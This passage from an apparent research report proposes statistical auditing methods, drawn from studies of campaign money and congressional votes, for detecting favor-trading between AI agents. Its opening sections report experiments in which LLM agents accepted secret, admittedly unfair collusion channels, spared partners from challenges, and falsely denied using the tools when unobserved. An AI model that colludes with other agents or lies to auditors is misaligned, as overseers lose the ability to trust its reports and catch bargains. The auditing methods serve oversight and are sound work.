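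In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) found that agents formed working partnerships in a card game called Liar's Bar. Four players take turns laying cards face down and claiming that they match a target card. Only the next player can challenge a claim. Players risk elimination if they are caught bluffing or if they challenge an honest claim.

Zeng and Rudzicz ran a 50-game series three times and compared it with games that had no private message channel. After 19 games, two of the players, running on the small models Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, could open such a channel if both agreed. The offer described the channel as secret and unfair to the others. The two players used it for the rest of the series.

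The pair challenged other players' claims 97.6 percent of the time on average before the channel opened and 30.7 percent afterward. When they had no channel, the same two players stayed at about 96 percent throughout. The pair's average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game, although they bluffed only slightly more often.

Their messages help to explain the change. A search for typical phrases found a promise not to challenge the partner in 73.7 percent of the 1,869 messages, and 79.6 percent revealed the sender's cards. The players were not prompted to make these promises, though the offer presented the channel as a way to coordinate. Zeng and Rudzicz also tested a secret hint that told partners not to challenge each other. The pair's challenge rate also fell in that test, from 85.0 to 49.5 percent, but the players were following advice.

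In the game that Zeng and Rudzicz report on, each player had a role much like a duty, which was to check the previous claim, and gave it up to benefit a partner. This resembles a supervisor accepting a payment and skipping an investigation. Because the favor is a challenge that never happens, an auditor would have to compare how often an agent checks different partners. The reported challenge rates fell, but they cover claims by all players, so they don't show how much of the fall came from sparing the partner.

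It is also unclear how conditional the promises were. Several of the published messages promise not to challenge the partner whatever happens, and one player said it was ready to be sacrificed for the alliance, so a player might have kept its promise even after its partner broke one. The players also gained from each other's leniency within the same series of games, often within the same game, so neither had to wait long for a favor to be returned.

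Most models were willing to enter such a partnership. Zeng and Rudzicz offered the channel and the hint to twelve models, and ten accepted both at least 98 percent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When a neutral description left out the words about unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and Qwen accepted it 58 percent of the time. A partnership also needed the other agent's consent, and many attempts failed because the other agent did not agree. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the hint but usually chose Claude as its partner, so only 3 percent of its attempts succeeded.

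The models' explanations don't suggest that they were thinking about future favors. GPT-4.1 often acknowledged that the tools were unfair and accepted them for their strategic benefit. Appeals to reciprocity didn't persuade Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zeng and Rudzicz made it ten offers in a row with increasing pressure, telling it that its partner had already accepted and that the other players would not show the same restraint. It refused every offer in all 20 attempts.

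Four newer models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, also accepted the neutrally described channel, and did so every time the prompt didn't mention an observer. When the researchers then asked agents that had accepted one of the secret tools whether they had done so, the agents denied it in 72 of 456 cases, almost always when the questioner could see only their report and not the record. Sonnet 5 always lied under those conditions, while Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also denied accepting some harmless tools, so a false denial doesn't prove that an agent has something to hide. An auditor should still rely on the system's records rather than the agent's answer.

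Agents may become lax together even without a secret channel. Choudhury and colleagues cite *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) as showing that agents can begin to violate protocols through repeated interaction, without being told to misbehave.

### How agents respond to a partner's past conduct

To exchange favors over time, agents must treat a partner differently depending on what that partner did before. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four games where each player does better by being selfish, but all do better if everyone cooperates, and told every model to maximize its own points.

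In the simplest game, the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates does the other a favor by giving up 1 point so that the other gains 2. The newer models almost never cooperated when players met only once, but they often did when the same players met repeatedly. The average score over all four games rose from 0.072 to 0.587, on a scale where 0 means that everyone is selfish and 1 means that everyone cooperates.

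The two tests used different models and differed in how much an agent gave up by helping, which may explain why the figure for single games is low while agents in FavorBench helped freely. An owner in FavorBench could usually help and still finish its own task, but a player who helps in the prisoner's dilemma loses a point despite having instructions to maximize its points. Owners also did fewer favors when they had fewer turns, which fits this explanation. Agents may need a reason to help only when helping means giving up more than a little.

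Meeting the same partner again gave the models a reason to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues also had the models change partners every round and showed them how each new partner had treated others. Cooperation averaged only 0.321 in this setup, and it fell to 0.227 when the models received more detail about the partner's history. The models evidently cooperated more based on their own dealings with a partner than on its reputation.

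In games with changing partners, the models were selfish 80 to 100 percent of the time toward players who had been selfish in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with a player who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. An agent that punishes selfishness without rewarding cooperation would make a poor partner in a chip strategy.

The models' written reasoning seldom mentioned reciprocity, even in repeated games with a fixed partner, and most of the mentions came from Gemini and Claude. The models most often justified cooperating by citing individual gain or strategic equilibrium. In repeated games, they also often considered whether they could trust or influence the other player. If the written reasoning can be trusted, this fits an exchange between self-interested players better than it fits gratitude.

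In the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed partner, cooperation was similar whether the chance of another round was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. This isn't surprising given the favor-game condition from section two. With a benefit of 2, a cost of 1 and an opportunity in every round, cooperation can last if δ is at least one half, and all three values are well above that. Testing values on both sides of one half would give better evidence of whether agents take the future of the relationship into account.

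### Debts that have to last

None of these experiments shows an agent returning a specific favor after a long delay. The repeated games in CoopEval come closest to a continuing exchange, but both players choose in every round, so each can respond immediately to the other's last move. The main games had a 0.8 chance of another round, for an average length of five rounds. At that probability, a player should give up 1 point for a guaranteed 2 points later only if the wait is three rounds or less (ln 2 / ln 1.25 ≈ 3.1). The players also saw only the last three rounds, so they could not see older favors.

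A deferred exchange between A and B would be harder, because A would have to help when B had nothing to offer, and B would have to remember the debt and repay it weeks later, after many unrelated decisions. CoopEval's players also couldn't pretend they had no chance to repay, because their opportunities were always visible.

In the experiments, AI agents helped each other, made offers and were lenient with each other, but they weren't shown to build up and collect on favors over many dealings. This doesn't mean they can't, since none of the setups gave them much opportunity. For now, an auditor who suspects such an arrangement can't rely on a known tendency of the models to return old favors, and has to find evidence in the particular agents' dealings.

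## Linking a payment to a decision by timing

If A pays B for approvals and neither waits long, B's favorable decisions should bunch around A's transfers. An auditor can look for this with an event window, which is a fixed stretch of time around each event of a chosen kind:

1. Choose the event, such as a loan from A to B.
2. Choose the window, such as the 24 hours after each loan.
3. Count B's favorable decisions for A in all the windows together.
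4. Use the base rate to work out how many decisions those windows would contain without any arrangement.
5. Calculate how often chance alone would produce a count at least as high as the real one.

Suppose the logs cover 180 days. A made 20 loans, all on different days, and B made 42 favorable decisions for A. Ten of those decisions came within 24 hours after a loan. The other 32 came in the remaining 160 days, which gives the familiar base rate of 0.2 a day. At that rate, the 20 one-day windows should contain four favorable decisions, not ten. If B's decisions occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of ten or more is

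P(N ≥ 10) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁹ e⁻⁴ 4ᵏ/k! ≈ 0.008

The auditor should exclude the window days when estimating the base rate. Including all 180 days would give a rate of 0.23 and an expected count of 4.7, because any approvals A had bought would raise the base rate they are judged against.

The 0.8 percent figure also depends on treating the base rate as exact, although that rate comes from only 32 decisions. To avoid this, the auditor can repeatedly scatter all 42 decisions at random over the 180 days and see how often ten or more land in the windows. That happens about 1.5 percent of the time. The random scattering is a simple null model, a statistical description of what the records would look like if the agents had no arrangement.

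The result applies to the loans as a group. After any single loan, there is an 18 percent chance that B will make a favorable decision for A within a day even if the two are unrelated, so one such pair is weak evidence. About four of the ten decisions would probably have happened without the loans, and their timing doesn't reveal which four. The auditor should also choose the window before looking at the results. An auditor who tries windows of one hour, six hours, a day and three days and reports the most striking one will find an excess by luck more often than the calculation suggests.

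### Payment before the decision and payment after it

A window that covers only the 24 hours after each loan will miss any arrangement in which A pays after the decision. For example, B might approve a request on Monday and receive 100 credits on Tuesday. To catch payments made before or after a decision, the auditor can count A's loans in the 24 hours on each side of B's decisions. With 42 decisions and 20 loans in 180 days, if the timing were random, about 4.7 loans would fall in the day before a decision and another 4.7 in the day after.

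It is better to count payments before and after the decisions separately. If the excess comes mostly before the decisions, A can't simply have been reacting to them, though it may have expected them. If it comes mostly afterward, A may have been keeping a promise, or it may have been grateful for a decision that B made on the merits. An excess on both sides would fit a bargain in which A pays part in advance and the rest afterward, but it would also fit a busy week in which the agents do more of everything.

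### Farm votes and campaign contributions

Economists have used timing to ask whether campaign contributions buy votes in the US Congress. Members of the House of Representatives face election every two years, so their contributions can be grouped into two-year election cycles. In *Campaign Contributions and Congressional Voting*, Stratmann (1995) analyzed ten House votes from 1981 and 1985 on price supports and quotas for farm products. For each vote, he separately estimated the effects of farm-industry contributions from the current cycle and from the previous one.

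Most of the estimated effects were statistically significant, and contributions made around the time of the vote had a larger effect than those made one or two years earlier. Farm interests won seven of the ten votes. Stratmann estimated that they would have lost five of those seven without contributions.

The older money still mattered. Dairy contributions from the 1983–84 cycle, for example, helped to explain a dairy vote late in 1985, as did contributions from earlier that year. An auditor who looked only at the days around a decision would miss the effect of these earlier contributions. The estimate of five lost votes is less certain than the comparison of old and recent money, because it requires predicting how hundreds of members would have voted without any farm money.

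Stratmann (1998), in *The Market for Congressional Votes*, then used a much finer time scale, examining weekly contributions from farm political action committees (PACs), which collect money and give it to candidates. Contributions rose around both elections and votes on farm subsidies. A PAC that only wanted to help its preferred candidates win would have reason to give more before elections, but not before farm votes. The increase around farm subsidy votes was larger than the one around primary elections but smaller than the one around the general election. *Do Campaign Contributions from Farmers Influence Agricultural Policy*, a later study of a vote on cotton subsidies, describes Stratmann's result as a strong clustering of contributions around votes on farm bill amendments.

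Stratmann explains the clustering as a defense against cheating. No court would enforce an agreement to trade money for a vote, so a PAC that pays a year early risks the legislator forgetting the deal or breaking it. Paying close to the vote is an easy way to reduce that risk, and his results fit this explanation.

Agents A and B also have no court to enforce repayment, but they may have less need to pay promptly. As the favor game in section two showed, a very patient agent may be willing to wait months for a repayment it can count on. If each agent trusts the other to keep its notes and stay in its job, they could spread their exchanges out, and a test with a one-day window would find nothing.

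The clustering also has innocent explanations. A farm vote draws donors' attention to Congress, and legislators may use the occasion to ask for money. Donors may also give to legislators who already agree with them. The wider evidence that contributions buy votes is mixed too. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) found that only one in four earlier studies supported the idea.

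### Narrow wins and narrow losses

An auditor could control for attention by comparing decisions that attracted equal attention but had different outcomes. Matter and Slotwinski did this for the US House in *Precise Control over Legislative Vote Outcomes* (2016), using 12,404 roll calls (votes that record each member's position) from 1990 to 2014 and the dates of contributions to members. They published an extended version with Paolo Roberti, *Vote Buying in the US Congress* (2019). Both are working papers.

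When all 435 House members vote, a bill that needs a simple majority passes with 218 yes votes and fails with 217. Before the vote, a bill that ends up with 218 should look much like one that ends up with 217, because both are contested, both attract lobbyists, and neither result is certain. If donors merely give more around contested votes, donations should be similarly high for bills that barely pass and bills that barely fail.

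The 2019 version includes a model of why vote buying would produce a jump. Suppose an interest group wants a bill to pass and knows how each legislator leans. It will pay only as many legislators as it needs, starting with those who are almost indifferent, because they want the least. Each further vote costs more, since the next legislator dislikes the bill more. If the bill is short by a share s of the votes, the total cost is approximately

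s²/(2γ)

where γ measures how much legislators value money compared with policy. A bill that is short by 2 percent of the votes therefore costs four times as much to rescue as one that is short by 1 percent. The group gives up on bills that are far behind and pushes the close ones just over the line. In the records, this would leave a surplus of narrow passages, and extra donations around them.

Matter and colleagues found both. They estimated how often votes landed just above and just below the line. They also totaled all donations to representatives for each day from four weeks before a vote to four weeks after it, and compared the daily totals for narrow passages and narrow defeats.

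| | All years | Election years | Other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll calls | 12,404 | 5,651 | 6,753 |
| Frequency of outcomes just above the line, relative to just below | 1.8 times | 3.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Chance of so large a difference if there were no real jump | 1.5% | 0.3% | 52% |
| Extra donations per day around narrow passages | $194,000 | $285,000 | $54,000 |
| 99% confidence interval for the extra donations | $123,000 to $267,000 | $160,000 to $417,000 | −$29,000 to $159,000 |

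Matter and Slotwinski also fitted a smooth curve to the outcomes farther from the line and used it to predict how many votes should have fallen close to the line. The percentage point above the line contained about 357 more votes than predicted, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 180 to 540. This estimate is approximate because they chose by eye which range to leave out when fitting the curve.

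The study found no clear shortage of votes just below the threshold for passage. There should have been a shortage there if donors had mainly rescued bills that were about to fail by a vote or two. The surplus just above the threshold may instead include bills that were originally further behind, or votes that somebody called only because the bill was going to pass.

### The days around the vote

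The researchers then repeated the comparison for one six-day period after another. In election years, donations were clearly higher around narrow passages than around narrow defeats from about ten days before the vote to the day after it, and again from about 15 to 24 days after it. Other years showed no clear pattern.

The gap in donations before the vote is the most useful part of this result, because donors who only rewarded winners would have had to wait for the outcome. Each estimate covers a day and the five days after it, so the estimates for the last few days before the vote include some donations made after it, but those for ten to six days before the vote use only earlier donations. Matter and colleagues suggest that donors used money first to motivate legislators and later to reward those who had kept their word. This would be the mixed arrangement from the example of A and B,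 with part of the payment made in advance and part after delivery.

Several further checks fit this interpretation:

- The jump in election-year donations appeared for members who had voted yes, but not for those who had voted no.
- Very small individual donations, which the researchers tested with limits from $30 to $100, showed no jump. People rarely give such sums to win a particular vote.
- The pattern appeared for subjects such as agriculture and energy, where small, well-organized groups have a lot at stake. It did not appear for subjects such as civil rights and social welfare.
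- Other percentages of yes votes, at which nothing changes for the bill, showed no comparable jump.

The confidence intervals may be too narrow if the calculation treats all observations as independent. The House held about 500 roll calls a year, so the 57-day windows overlap heavily, and an average day's donations count toward about 77 different votes. The records also don't link donations to bills. A check a member received on a Tuesday might relate to that week's energy vote, to another vote the same afternoon, or to no vote.

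### Why election years might differ

Members need campaign money most in an election year, which would correspond to a higher γ in the model. Money then buys more, so interest groups can afford to rescue bills that are further behind. Matter and colleagues acknowledge that election years could instead have made members more careful, since voters and journalists watch more closely.

The difference between the two kinds of year is better established for money than for votes. The 99 percent intervals for extra donations come close to overlapping but do not. Matter and Slotwinski's intervals for the surplus of narrow passages overlap considerably, so the surplus in other years could be larger than estimated. Donations also peak just before November elections, which could have distorted the result. The researchers repeated the analysis without November votes, and again without votes from October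 to December, and say that the findings still held.

### Other explanations for the surplus

A surplus of narrow passages shows that somebody could steer close votes quite precisely, but it doesn't show who. Matter and Slotwinski list several possibilities besides money:

- Party leaders may put pressure on members. They may also collect promises from members who would rather vote no but will vote yes if the leaders need them. The leaders would call in just enough of those promises to win.
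- Members may trade votes with one another, which political scientists call logrolling. Each supports what the other wants most, and a member who buys votes this way also has no reason to buy more than necessary.
- Lobbyists may persuade the right members with information alone.
- The sponsors may adjust the bill until the last undecided member finds it just acceptable.

The later version adds that leaders might postpone a vote until they are sure of winning. The researchers checked this by counting postponements and found that narrowly defeated bills had on average 4.67 more than narrowly passed ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if leaders did this, but the difference was not statistically significant.

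Matter and colleagues argue that such mechanisms could explain the surplus of passages but not the simultaneous jump in donations. They make an exception for trades that an interest group arranges among legislators and then supplements with money, which they count as a form of vote buying.

The argument is weaker against party pressure as an explanation. The donations in the study include money from party organizations, which also jumped in election years, by about $80,000 a day. If party leaders pressed members for a vote and then helped them with their campaigns, that would produce both a surplus of narrow passages and extra donations. Donations from corporations and other organizations jumped by more, about $148,000 a day, and party money can't directly explain that. But the bills that party leaders push hardest may also have the richest supporters. Narrow wins and narrow losses would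 then differ in more than the outcome, and the comparison depends on their being otherwise alike.

Matter and Slotwinski also estimated that a 1 percent increase in donations would be associated with about 2.5 percent more narrow passages in election years. They call this an upper limit because the calculation attributes the entire surplus to donations.

### What an auditor can borrow

Agents' logs suit this method better than campaign records in some ways. They record the time of a loan to the second, rather than just the date as for a donation, and can link each of B's approvals to a particular request. Agents may also make more decisions in a month than a legislature does in a year, which would give the auditor many more events to count.

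Exact times allow much shorter windows. If B's favorable decisions were spread evenly around the clock, the 20 one-hour windows after A's loans would together contain an average of only 0.17 of them. Three or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such records. Because longer windows include more coincidences, a short window is very effective when B repays quickly, but it misses repayments that come later.

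The comparison of narrow wins and losses can also apply here if B uses a pass mark. Suppose B scores each request out of 100 and approves those that reach 70. An auditor finds that 24 of A's requests scored 70 or 71, and only nine scored 68 or 69. If each of those 33 requests had been equally likely to pass or fail, at least 24 would have passed less than 1 percent of the time.

This could mean that B rounds up A's scores as a favor. But A may also have learned where the pass mark is and revised its weaker requests until they reached it, or B may be lenient with every agent near the pass mark. Other agents' scores would help to rule out general leniency. The auditor can then check whether A's loans cluster around the requests that barely passed, rather than around all requests near the pass mark. This comparison works only if the requests just above and just below the pass mark are similar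 in quality.

### Agents that keep the same schedule

Software often runs at fixed times, which can make the simple test give a false positive. Suppose A lends out its leftover budget every Monday morning, when the budget resets, and B goes through its queue of requests every Monday afternoon. B still makes 1.4 favorable decisions for A in an average week, or 0.2 a day, but now they all fall on Mondays. An auditor who assumed that decisions were spread evenly over the week would expect four favorable decisions in the 20 one-day windows after A's loans but find about 28, even though neither agent was responding to the other.

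People's schedules can also make a payment fall close to a decision by coincidence. *Timing Matters*, a study of PAC contributions to House members in 1993–94, found that contributions peaked around the deadlines of the Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance. But donors and legislators vary their habits more than two programs that start at the same minute every week. Precise timing between agents can therefore make a coincidence look like stronger evidence of a link than it is.

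The auditor can correct for a schedule by comparing days that fall at the same point in it. Suppose that over 26 weeks, A lends on 20 Mondays and has nothing to lend on the other six. If B makes 28 favorable decisions on the Mondays with a loan and eight on those without, the rates are 1.4 and 1.3 per Monday, and the apparent link disappears. When scattering decisions at random, the auditor would move them only from one Monday to another, so that the null model keeps the agents' real working hours.

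If A lends every Monday, there are no Mondays without a loan for comparison. The company could then move A's loans to Thursdays for a few months while B keeps handling its queue on Mondays. If B still approved A's requests at the usual rate, the fact that loans and approvals used to fall on the same day would no longer be evidence of a quick exchange, though B might still be repaying the loans four days later.

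## Telling a purchased decision from a shared preference

Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. This is the main objection to claims that money buys votes, and it applies to agents too. If agent A lends credits mostly to reviewers that already favor its kind of work, its loans will correlate with their approvals even if no reviewer ever takes a loan into account.

A donation that buys a vote changes what the legislator does, but donors also support legislators who already agree with them. In that case, the legislator's views cause both the donation and the vote, and the vote would have been the same without the money. Donations and votes are correlated in both situations.

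Suppose a legislature has 200 members friendly to an industry and 200 hostile to it. Friendly members vote for the industry 90 percent of the time and hostile members 20 percent, whether or not they receive donations. The industry donates to 160 friendly members and 20 hostile ones.

| | Received a donation | Of these, voted yes | Received nothing | Of these, voted yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 160 | 144 (90%) | 40 | 36 (90%) |
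| Hostile | 20 | 4 (20%) | 180 | 36 (20%) |
| All | 180 | 148 (82%) | 220 | 72 (33%) |

Members who received money voted yes 82 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the rest, although the money had no effect. The gap disappears if we look at friendly and hostile members separately. Researchers can't observe friendliness directly, so they might use party membership instead, but an imperfect measure of preference removes only part of the gap. If 80 percent of friendly members belong to one party and 80 percent of hostile members to the other, comparing members only within their own party reduces the gap from 49 percentage points to 35 in one party and 43 in the other.

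Comparing the votes of members who did and didn't receive donations can also miss a real effect if donors pay undecided members rather than certain supporters, as in the vote-buying model in section four. *Do Campaign Contributions from Farmers Influence Agricultural Policy* found that cotton farmers and cotton PACs gave most to legislators with a moderate number of cotton farmers in their districts. Undecided members vote yes less often than certain supporters, so effective donations could look useless.

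### How the effect shrinks as controls are added

The survey mentioned in section four, by Ansolabehere and colleagues, covered nearly 40 studies of donations and votes. Its one-in-four result counts estimates rather than studies. Of the 472 estimates with a recorded outcome in the survey's table, 124 were statistically significant in the expected direction. But four large studies supplied more than half of the 472 and found few effects. In 18 of the 34 studies with a full count, at least half of the estimates were significant. Neither count settles whether donations influence votes, because many of the studies didn't control well for shared preferences, and researchers may have picked votes on which they expected money to matter.

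Ansolabehere and colleagues also ran their own analysis, using the scores from 0 to 100 that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave House members for voting its way between 1978 and 1994. They compared members in three ways. The strictest used fixed effects for each legislator, so it compared each member only with the same member's record in other years. This removes the influence of any view a member holds throughout a career.

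| What the comparison holds constant | Effect of $60,000 more from corporate PACs | Effect of $50,000 more from union PACs |
|---|---|---|
| Party and the district's political leanings | +1.9 points | −5.7 points |
| Party and district | +0.4 | −2.2 |
| The individual legislator | +0.1 | −0.7 |

The estimates in the last row are not statistically significant. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican, by contrast, raised a district's score by more than 30 points.

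Stratmann had estimated that $192,000 in sugar industry donations saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that if votes were that cheap, companies should be eager to buy them. But only 4 percent of PAC donations to congressional candidates were at or near the legal limit, and 40 percent of the 500 largest US companies had no PAC. The researchers conclude that most political giving resembles giving to charity.

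An auditor could similarly ask why A leaves credits unused if a small loan buys a valuable approval. Unused credits are weaker evidence of innocence between agents, because A may be trying to avoid attention, or may have reached the limit of a chip strategy and be waiting for B to return a favor.

### Repeated votes on the same question

A score based on a dozen or more votes can easily miss the influence of a donor who cares about only one of them. Researchers who suspect vote buying have therefore looked for cases where the same legislators voted twice on nearly the same question.

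With two yes-or-no votes, the comparison works as follows. Let α be a legislator's constant leaning toward yes, x₁ and x₂ the donations received around each vote, and β the effect of a donation. In the standard logit model, the odds of a yes vote are e^(α + βx). For a legislator who voted yes exactly once, the probability that it was the second time is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(x₂ − x₁)))

The leaning α has canceled out. If donations have no effect, or didn't change, the probability is one half. We can't learn anything about β from legislators who voted the same way both times, since a strong enough leaning would explain their votes whatever donations they received.

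*Can Special Interests Buy Congressional Votes?* (Stratmann, 2002) compared changes in donations with changes in House votes between 1991 and 1998 on repealing the Glass-Steagall Act, a law that kept commercial and investment banking apart. Changes in donations were correlated with changes in votes. Donations from competing groups partly offset each other, and junior members responded to donations more than senior ones.

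*Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian, 2022) examines House votes on two similar proposals to cut back the federal sugar program. The House rejected the first in 2013 by 221 votes to 206. Sugar donations to sitting members then rose by more than 50 percent after inflation, and the second proposal lost by 278 to 137 in 2018. In the 93 districts where the representative's vote changed, the estimated chance of a vote for reform was about 75 percent with no sugar donations and about 20 percent with $15,500.

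In 40 of the 93 districts, a different person held the seat in 2018. Thirty-two of these newcomers voted against reform after their predecessors had supported it, and sugar donations to those seats rose by about 300 percent. Holding the district constant doesn't help much here, because the industry may have supported newcomers who already liked the program. The 53 members who were present both times and changed their own votes provide better evidence, and donations still had a significant effect among them. The result also held when Grier and colleagues counted only money received in the year before each vote, so it doesn't depend on rewards paid afterward.

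This method controls only for preferences that stay the same. A member who comes to favor sugar farmers for some other reason may attract more sugar money and also vote differently. Events between 2013 and 2018 could also have turned the whole House against reform while donations were rising. The study is more convincing to the extent that the members whose donations rose most were also the most likely to switch their votes.

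Grier and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the conflicting studies, which they admit is a generalization. Studies that use broad measures, such as all business donations and a general business score, tend to find little effect once they compare legislators with themselves, while studies of a narrow issue with an obvious financial interest tend to find one. They also cite a later review, Stratmann's *Some talk* (2005), as evidence against the sceptical survey.

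The cotton study is a counterexample. It found no significant effect of donations from farmers or PACs on the vote on a 2007 proposal to cut direct payments to cotton farmers by 10 percent, an issue about as narrow as sugar. But it covered only one vote, so it had to correct for shared preference with a statistical model rather than by comparing different votes by the same member. Such corrections can give very different answers. Magee, in *Why Do Political Action Committees Give Money to Candidates?*, notes that one researcher found no effect on any of seven issues, while another, using the same method, found effects on eight of ten farm bills.

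An auditor can compare how often B approved A's borderline requests before and after A's first loan. Suppose B approved 40 percent in the three months before the loan and 60 percent in the three months after. Over the same period, B's approval rate for other agents' borderline requests rose from 40 to 55 percent. B seems to have become more lenient in general, so the loans could explain only five points of the 20-point increase. Someone other than B should decide which requests were borderline, because B could hide a favor by describing a weak request as a strong one.

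The developer may also update B's underlying model in the month of the first loan. The update could abruptly change B's preferences while B keeps the same name in the logs, so the auditor should compare decisions only within one model version. This comparison also can't detect an arrangement that began with the first recorded request and never changed, because the logs contain no earlier decisions to compare against.

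### The last term before retirement

A legislator who is about to retire doesn't need campaign donations, so the legislator's votes should change if donations were buying them and stay the same if donors were supporting a like-minded politician.

This follows from the favor game in section two, in which players give something up to do a favor only so that they keep receiving favors later. With no future dealings, even a favor that requires giving up very little isn't worth doing. But the players must learn of the end only after the exchange has begun. If both knew the date from the start, neither would do a favor in the last period, so neither would have a reason to do one in the period before it, and so on back to the first period.

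*Do Campaign Donations Alter How a Politician Votes?* (Bronars and Lott, 1997) applied this test to House members who had served at least two terms between 1977 and 1990. Of the 661 members, 91 retired. PAC donations to a retiring member fell by an average of $73,650 in 1982 dollars between the last two terms, while donations to the average member rose by $14,670. Bronars and Lott then used voting scores from groups such as the labor federation AFL-CIO to check whether retirees' votes moved away from their former donors' positions.

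Retiring politicians mostly did not change how they voted when their donations fell. Those who lost more than half of their union donations became 0.14 points more pro-union on a 100-point scale. Of 15 estimates of whether retirees' votes followed their falling donations, 11 went in the opposite direction from what vote buying would predict. The main exceptions were a link between donations and votes on national security, and a handful of members who depended unusually heavily on conservative PACs. Bronars and Lott conclude that donors help to elect people who already share their values. The 20 PACs they interviewed said they almost never gave to two opponents in the same race, which a group that only wanted influence over the winner might do.

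The test is less decisive than Bronars and Lott suggest. The union figure of 0.14 has a standard error of 2.58, so the true change could plausibly be anywhere from about −5 to +5 points. Retirees who had received union money lost an average of $16,900 of it, and the simplest estimate by Ansolabehere and colleagues would predict a change of only about two points from a loss of that size. The two studies used different voting scores and may have adjusted for inflation differently, but the comparison suggests that Bronars and Lott could easily have missed an effect as large as earlier correlations implied.

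The broad scores add to this problem. A single bought vote would move a score based on 13 votes by almost eight points, but a score based on 430 votes, the most in the study, by only 0.2 points.

The logic fails if the reward can come later. A retiring legislator might vote for an industry in the hope of a job there. Bronars and Lott looked for this among 27 members who retired in January 1979, 13 of whom went on to lobby or work for the government. They found no support for vote buying, but 27 people are too few to rule out such rewards. The Roosevelt Institute's *Fifty Shades of Green* (2017) found that representatives who left the House at the end of 2014 were much more likely to break with their party and side with the banks in votes on weakening Dodd-Frank, the financial reform law of 2010. They may have been thinking of future employers, or they may have no longer needed to please voters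 who disliked banks.

A company can run this test on purpose. It could tell B that in 30 days another agent will take over A's requests and that the two will have no further dealings. Different explanations of B's past leniency predict different behavior during those 30 days:

| Why B has favored A | What B should do after the announcement |
|---|---|
| It expects more favors from A | Approve fewer of A's weak requests |
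| It is grateful for past loans | Keep favoring A |
| It likes A's kind of work | Keep favoring A |
| It expects payment after the end | Keep favoring A, perhaps more than before |

A drop in approvals would be strong evidence of a bargain, and the test is one of the few ways to tell a bargain from gratitude. If approvals don't drop, the auditor learns less. The company also has to make sure that A and B's dealings actually end. A could still collect the debt from B's successor if the successor inherits B's notes, or from B itself if the two meet in another task.

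It is uncertain whether AI agents would respond to such an announcement as the theory predicts. In the games that Tewolde and colleagues ran, newer models cooperated much more when they expected to meet again, which suggests they might. But those models knew the rules from the start, and nobody told them halfway through that the relationship was ending.

One pair of agents is also unlikely to produce enough decisions to reveal a change. Suppose B makes 0.3 favorable decisions a day for A and would make 0.2 without a bargain. Over 30 days, the expected number would fall from nine to six, but B would make six or fewer about one time in five even if nothing had changed. The company would have to end many such relationships, at randomly chosen dates, and combine the results.

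### Changing at random what the official knows

Random assignment can separate money from preference more cleanly, because it is unrelated to anyone's views. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. A random draw determined which offices learned that the members were donors.

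The groups requesting a meeting were otherwise alike, so shared preference can't explain a difference between the offices. Of the offices that weren't told about the donations, 2.4 percent made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available, according to a news report quoted by Election Law Blog. Offices that knew they were dealing with donors did so more often. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman say these were ordinary donors with no existing ties to the legislators.

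The experiment measured access to officials, not votes. An official may meet a donor and still vote as they would have anyway. It also isn't clear why donors got more access. In comments quoted by ThinkProgress, the researchers say that offices may have hoped to raise money from donors, but may also have expected them to be better informed or more likely to vote.

In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez ran a field experiment with public records requests in five US states and found no evidence that city governments favored donors. Public records laws leave officials less discretion than they have over their own calendars. If that explains why the experiment found no favoritism, an auditor should look for bought decisions where B's rules leave it the most freedom.

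The company could hide lenders from B in much the same way. All loans would go through a common pool, and B would learn the lender's name in a randomly chosen half of cases. If B approved more of A's requests after learning that A was the lender, that knowledge must have caused the increase. The result would not show whether B was grateful or keeping a bargain. A could spoil the experiment by telling B about the loan, so the company would have to check or block their messages.

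The company could also allow loans in randomly chosen months and block them in the others. The periods need to be long, because if A and B keep a running balance, B may spend a blocked month repaying loans from the month before, and the two kinds of month will look alike.

### Reviewers that are copies of one model

Shared preference may be a bigger problem for auditors of AI agents than for researchers who study Congress, because two agents can be copies of the same model. If A and B are copies, their shared training will tend to make A write requests the way B would, and B may find them convincing for that reason. B might then approve A's requests unusually often even if neither ever did the other a favor.

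If the company assigns A's borderline requests to reviewers at random, each reviewer receives requests of the same average quality, so any difference in approval rates beyond chance must come from the reviewers. B might still approve more requests because of its own preferences, so one of the reviewers should be a new copy of B's model with the same instructions but no notes about A.

Suppose the approval rates for A's borderline requests are as follows:

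| Reviewer | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| Reviewers built on other models | 40% |
| New copy of B's model, with no notes | 55% |
| B | 60% |

B is 20 points more favorable to A than the reviewers built on other models are. A new copy of B that has never dealt with A is already 15 points more favorable than those reviewers, so most of the gap comes from the model. B's history with A can account for only the remaining five points. Researchers studying Congress can't make this comparison, because they can't observe an identical legislator who has never met the donors.

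To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the company would need about 1,500 borderline requests for B and another 1,500 for the new copy. Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that B had sold its approvals. B's notes may record that A's earlier requests turned out well, which is a good reason to trust A and one that the new copy lacks. To find out whether B was responding to A's good record or to A's loans, the auditor would have to change one and keep the other fixed, which a replay experiment can do.

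## Finding reciprocal favors across many decisions

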